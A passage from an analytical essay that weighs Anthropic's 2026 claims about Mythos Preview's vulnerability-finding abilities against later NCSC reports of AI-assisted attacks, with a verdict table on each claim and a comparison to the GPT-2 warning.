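Withholding a single model could have only a limited effect. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued later in June that models anyone can download were already good enough to help with ordinary hacking. He thought governments should put more effort into improving defences than into restricting the best models.

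Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported on 3 November that experts had still not seen criminals exploiting flaws at a rate that matched the number being found.

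Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. These reports are compatible, because attackers can use AI to exploit old weaknesses rather than the newly discovered ones, as the NCSC described in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It partly blamed cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to AI.

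Anthropic had warned in April that AI could make attacks "much more frequent", and the November report fits that general forecast. But the rise does not by itself confirm the company's claim that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-tested software. The attacks the NCSC described would probably have increased even if Mythos Preview had been no better than Opus 4.6. The agency also gave no figure for the rise. It said the attackers' tools were easy to detect, so investigators may be noticing a larger share of these attacks than of others.

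Nor can anyone easily tell whether Project Glasswing prevented something worse, for the same reason that people still argue about the year 2000 bug.

Stronger evidence about AI's abilities came on 1 December, when the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had solved AISI's hardest simulation, in which the researchers had not planted any flaw for them to find. This supports Anthropic's view that such abilities would keep improving quickly, but it can't show whether the company described Mythos Preview accurately eight months earlier.

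### How the claims held up

On the public evidence up to early December 2026, the main claims deserve these verdicts:

| Claim | Who made it | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview was a leap in exploiting flaws | Anthropic | Supported | It was well ahead of the trend, and did best on AISI's own simulations |
| It was a leap in finding flaws | Anthropic | Undecided | Companies began spending more on searches at the same time |
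| It found thousands of serious flaws | Anthropic | Supported | Checkers confirmed 1,094 in open-source software, with thousands still to examine |
| AI could surpass all but the most skilled people at both | Anthropic | Undecided | Mozilla's experience suggests so, but curl's maintainers gained little |
| The spread of such abilities could do severe harm | Anthropic | Undecided | The attacks reported in November exploited familiar weaknesses |
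| The warning was a publicity routine | Marcus | Undecided | A sincere company could have acted in the same way |
| The June release showed that the danger had been exaggerated | Marcus | Unsupported | The public model blocked cybersecurity tasks |
| AI could already find and exploit flaws | Newport | Supported | Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown flaws |
| The improvement was only incremental | Newport | Unsupported for exploiting flaws, undecided for finding them | Harder benchmarks showed a large gain in exploiting flaws |
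| Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 | Various sceptics | Unsupported for the version partners received | The claim was roughly true of the early version |
| Small, free models could do the same work | Newport, citing AISLE | Unsupported | AISLE showed the models where to look |

### What GPT-2 could tell an observer in April 2026

In April 2026, people who remembered GPT-2 had good reasons to doubt that a disaster was imminent and that Anthropic could keep Mythos's abilities scarce for long. Several of the people behind the Mythos warning had issued the earlier one about GPT-2 while at OpenAI. That warning had brought OpenAI a great deal of attention, and no visible harm had followed. Other groups had copied GPT-2 within months.

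But the GPT-2 episode was no reason to doubt that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws. OpenAI had been right about what GPT-2 could do, and other researchers confirmed it by building their own versions. The misuse OpenAI warned about did not appear when expected. Anyone who remembered the episode as a company exaggerating its AI's abilities had drawn the wrong lesson, because OpenAI's accuracy about those abilities slightly supported Anthropic's claims.

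People also could not judge from GPT-2 how much harm Mythos Preview might do. Propagandists in 2019 could already hire people to write lies cheaply, so a program that wrote passable text about half the time may have been of little use to them. But very few people can find a serious flaw in a well-tested operating system, so a program that can do it gives criminals a skill they can't easily hire.

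One false alarm is also a very small sample. Laplace's rule, a simple way to estimate a rate from a few cases, starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. An observer using it would first expect half of such warnings to come true within a year. One failure would lower that estimate to a third, and even five in a row would lower it only to one in seven. Repairing software costs a bank far less than a serious break-in, so even a one-in-seven chance would have justified starting repairs.
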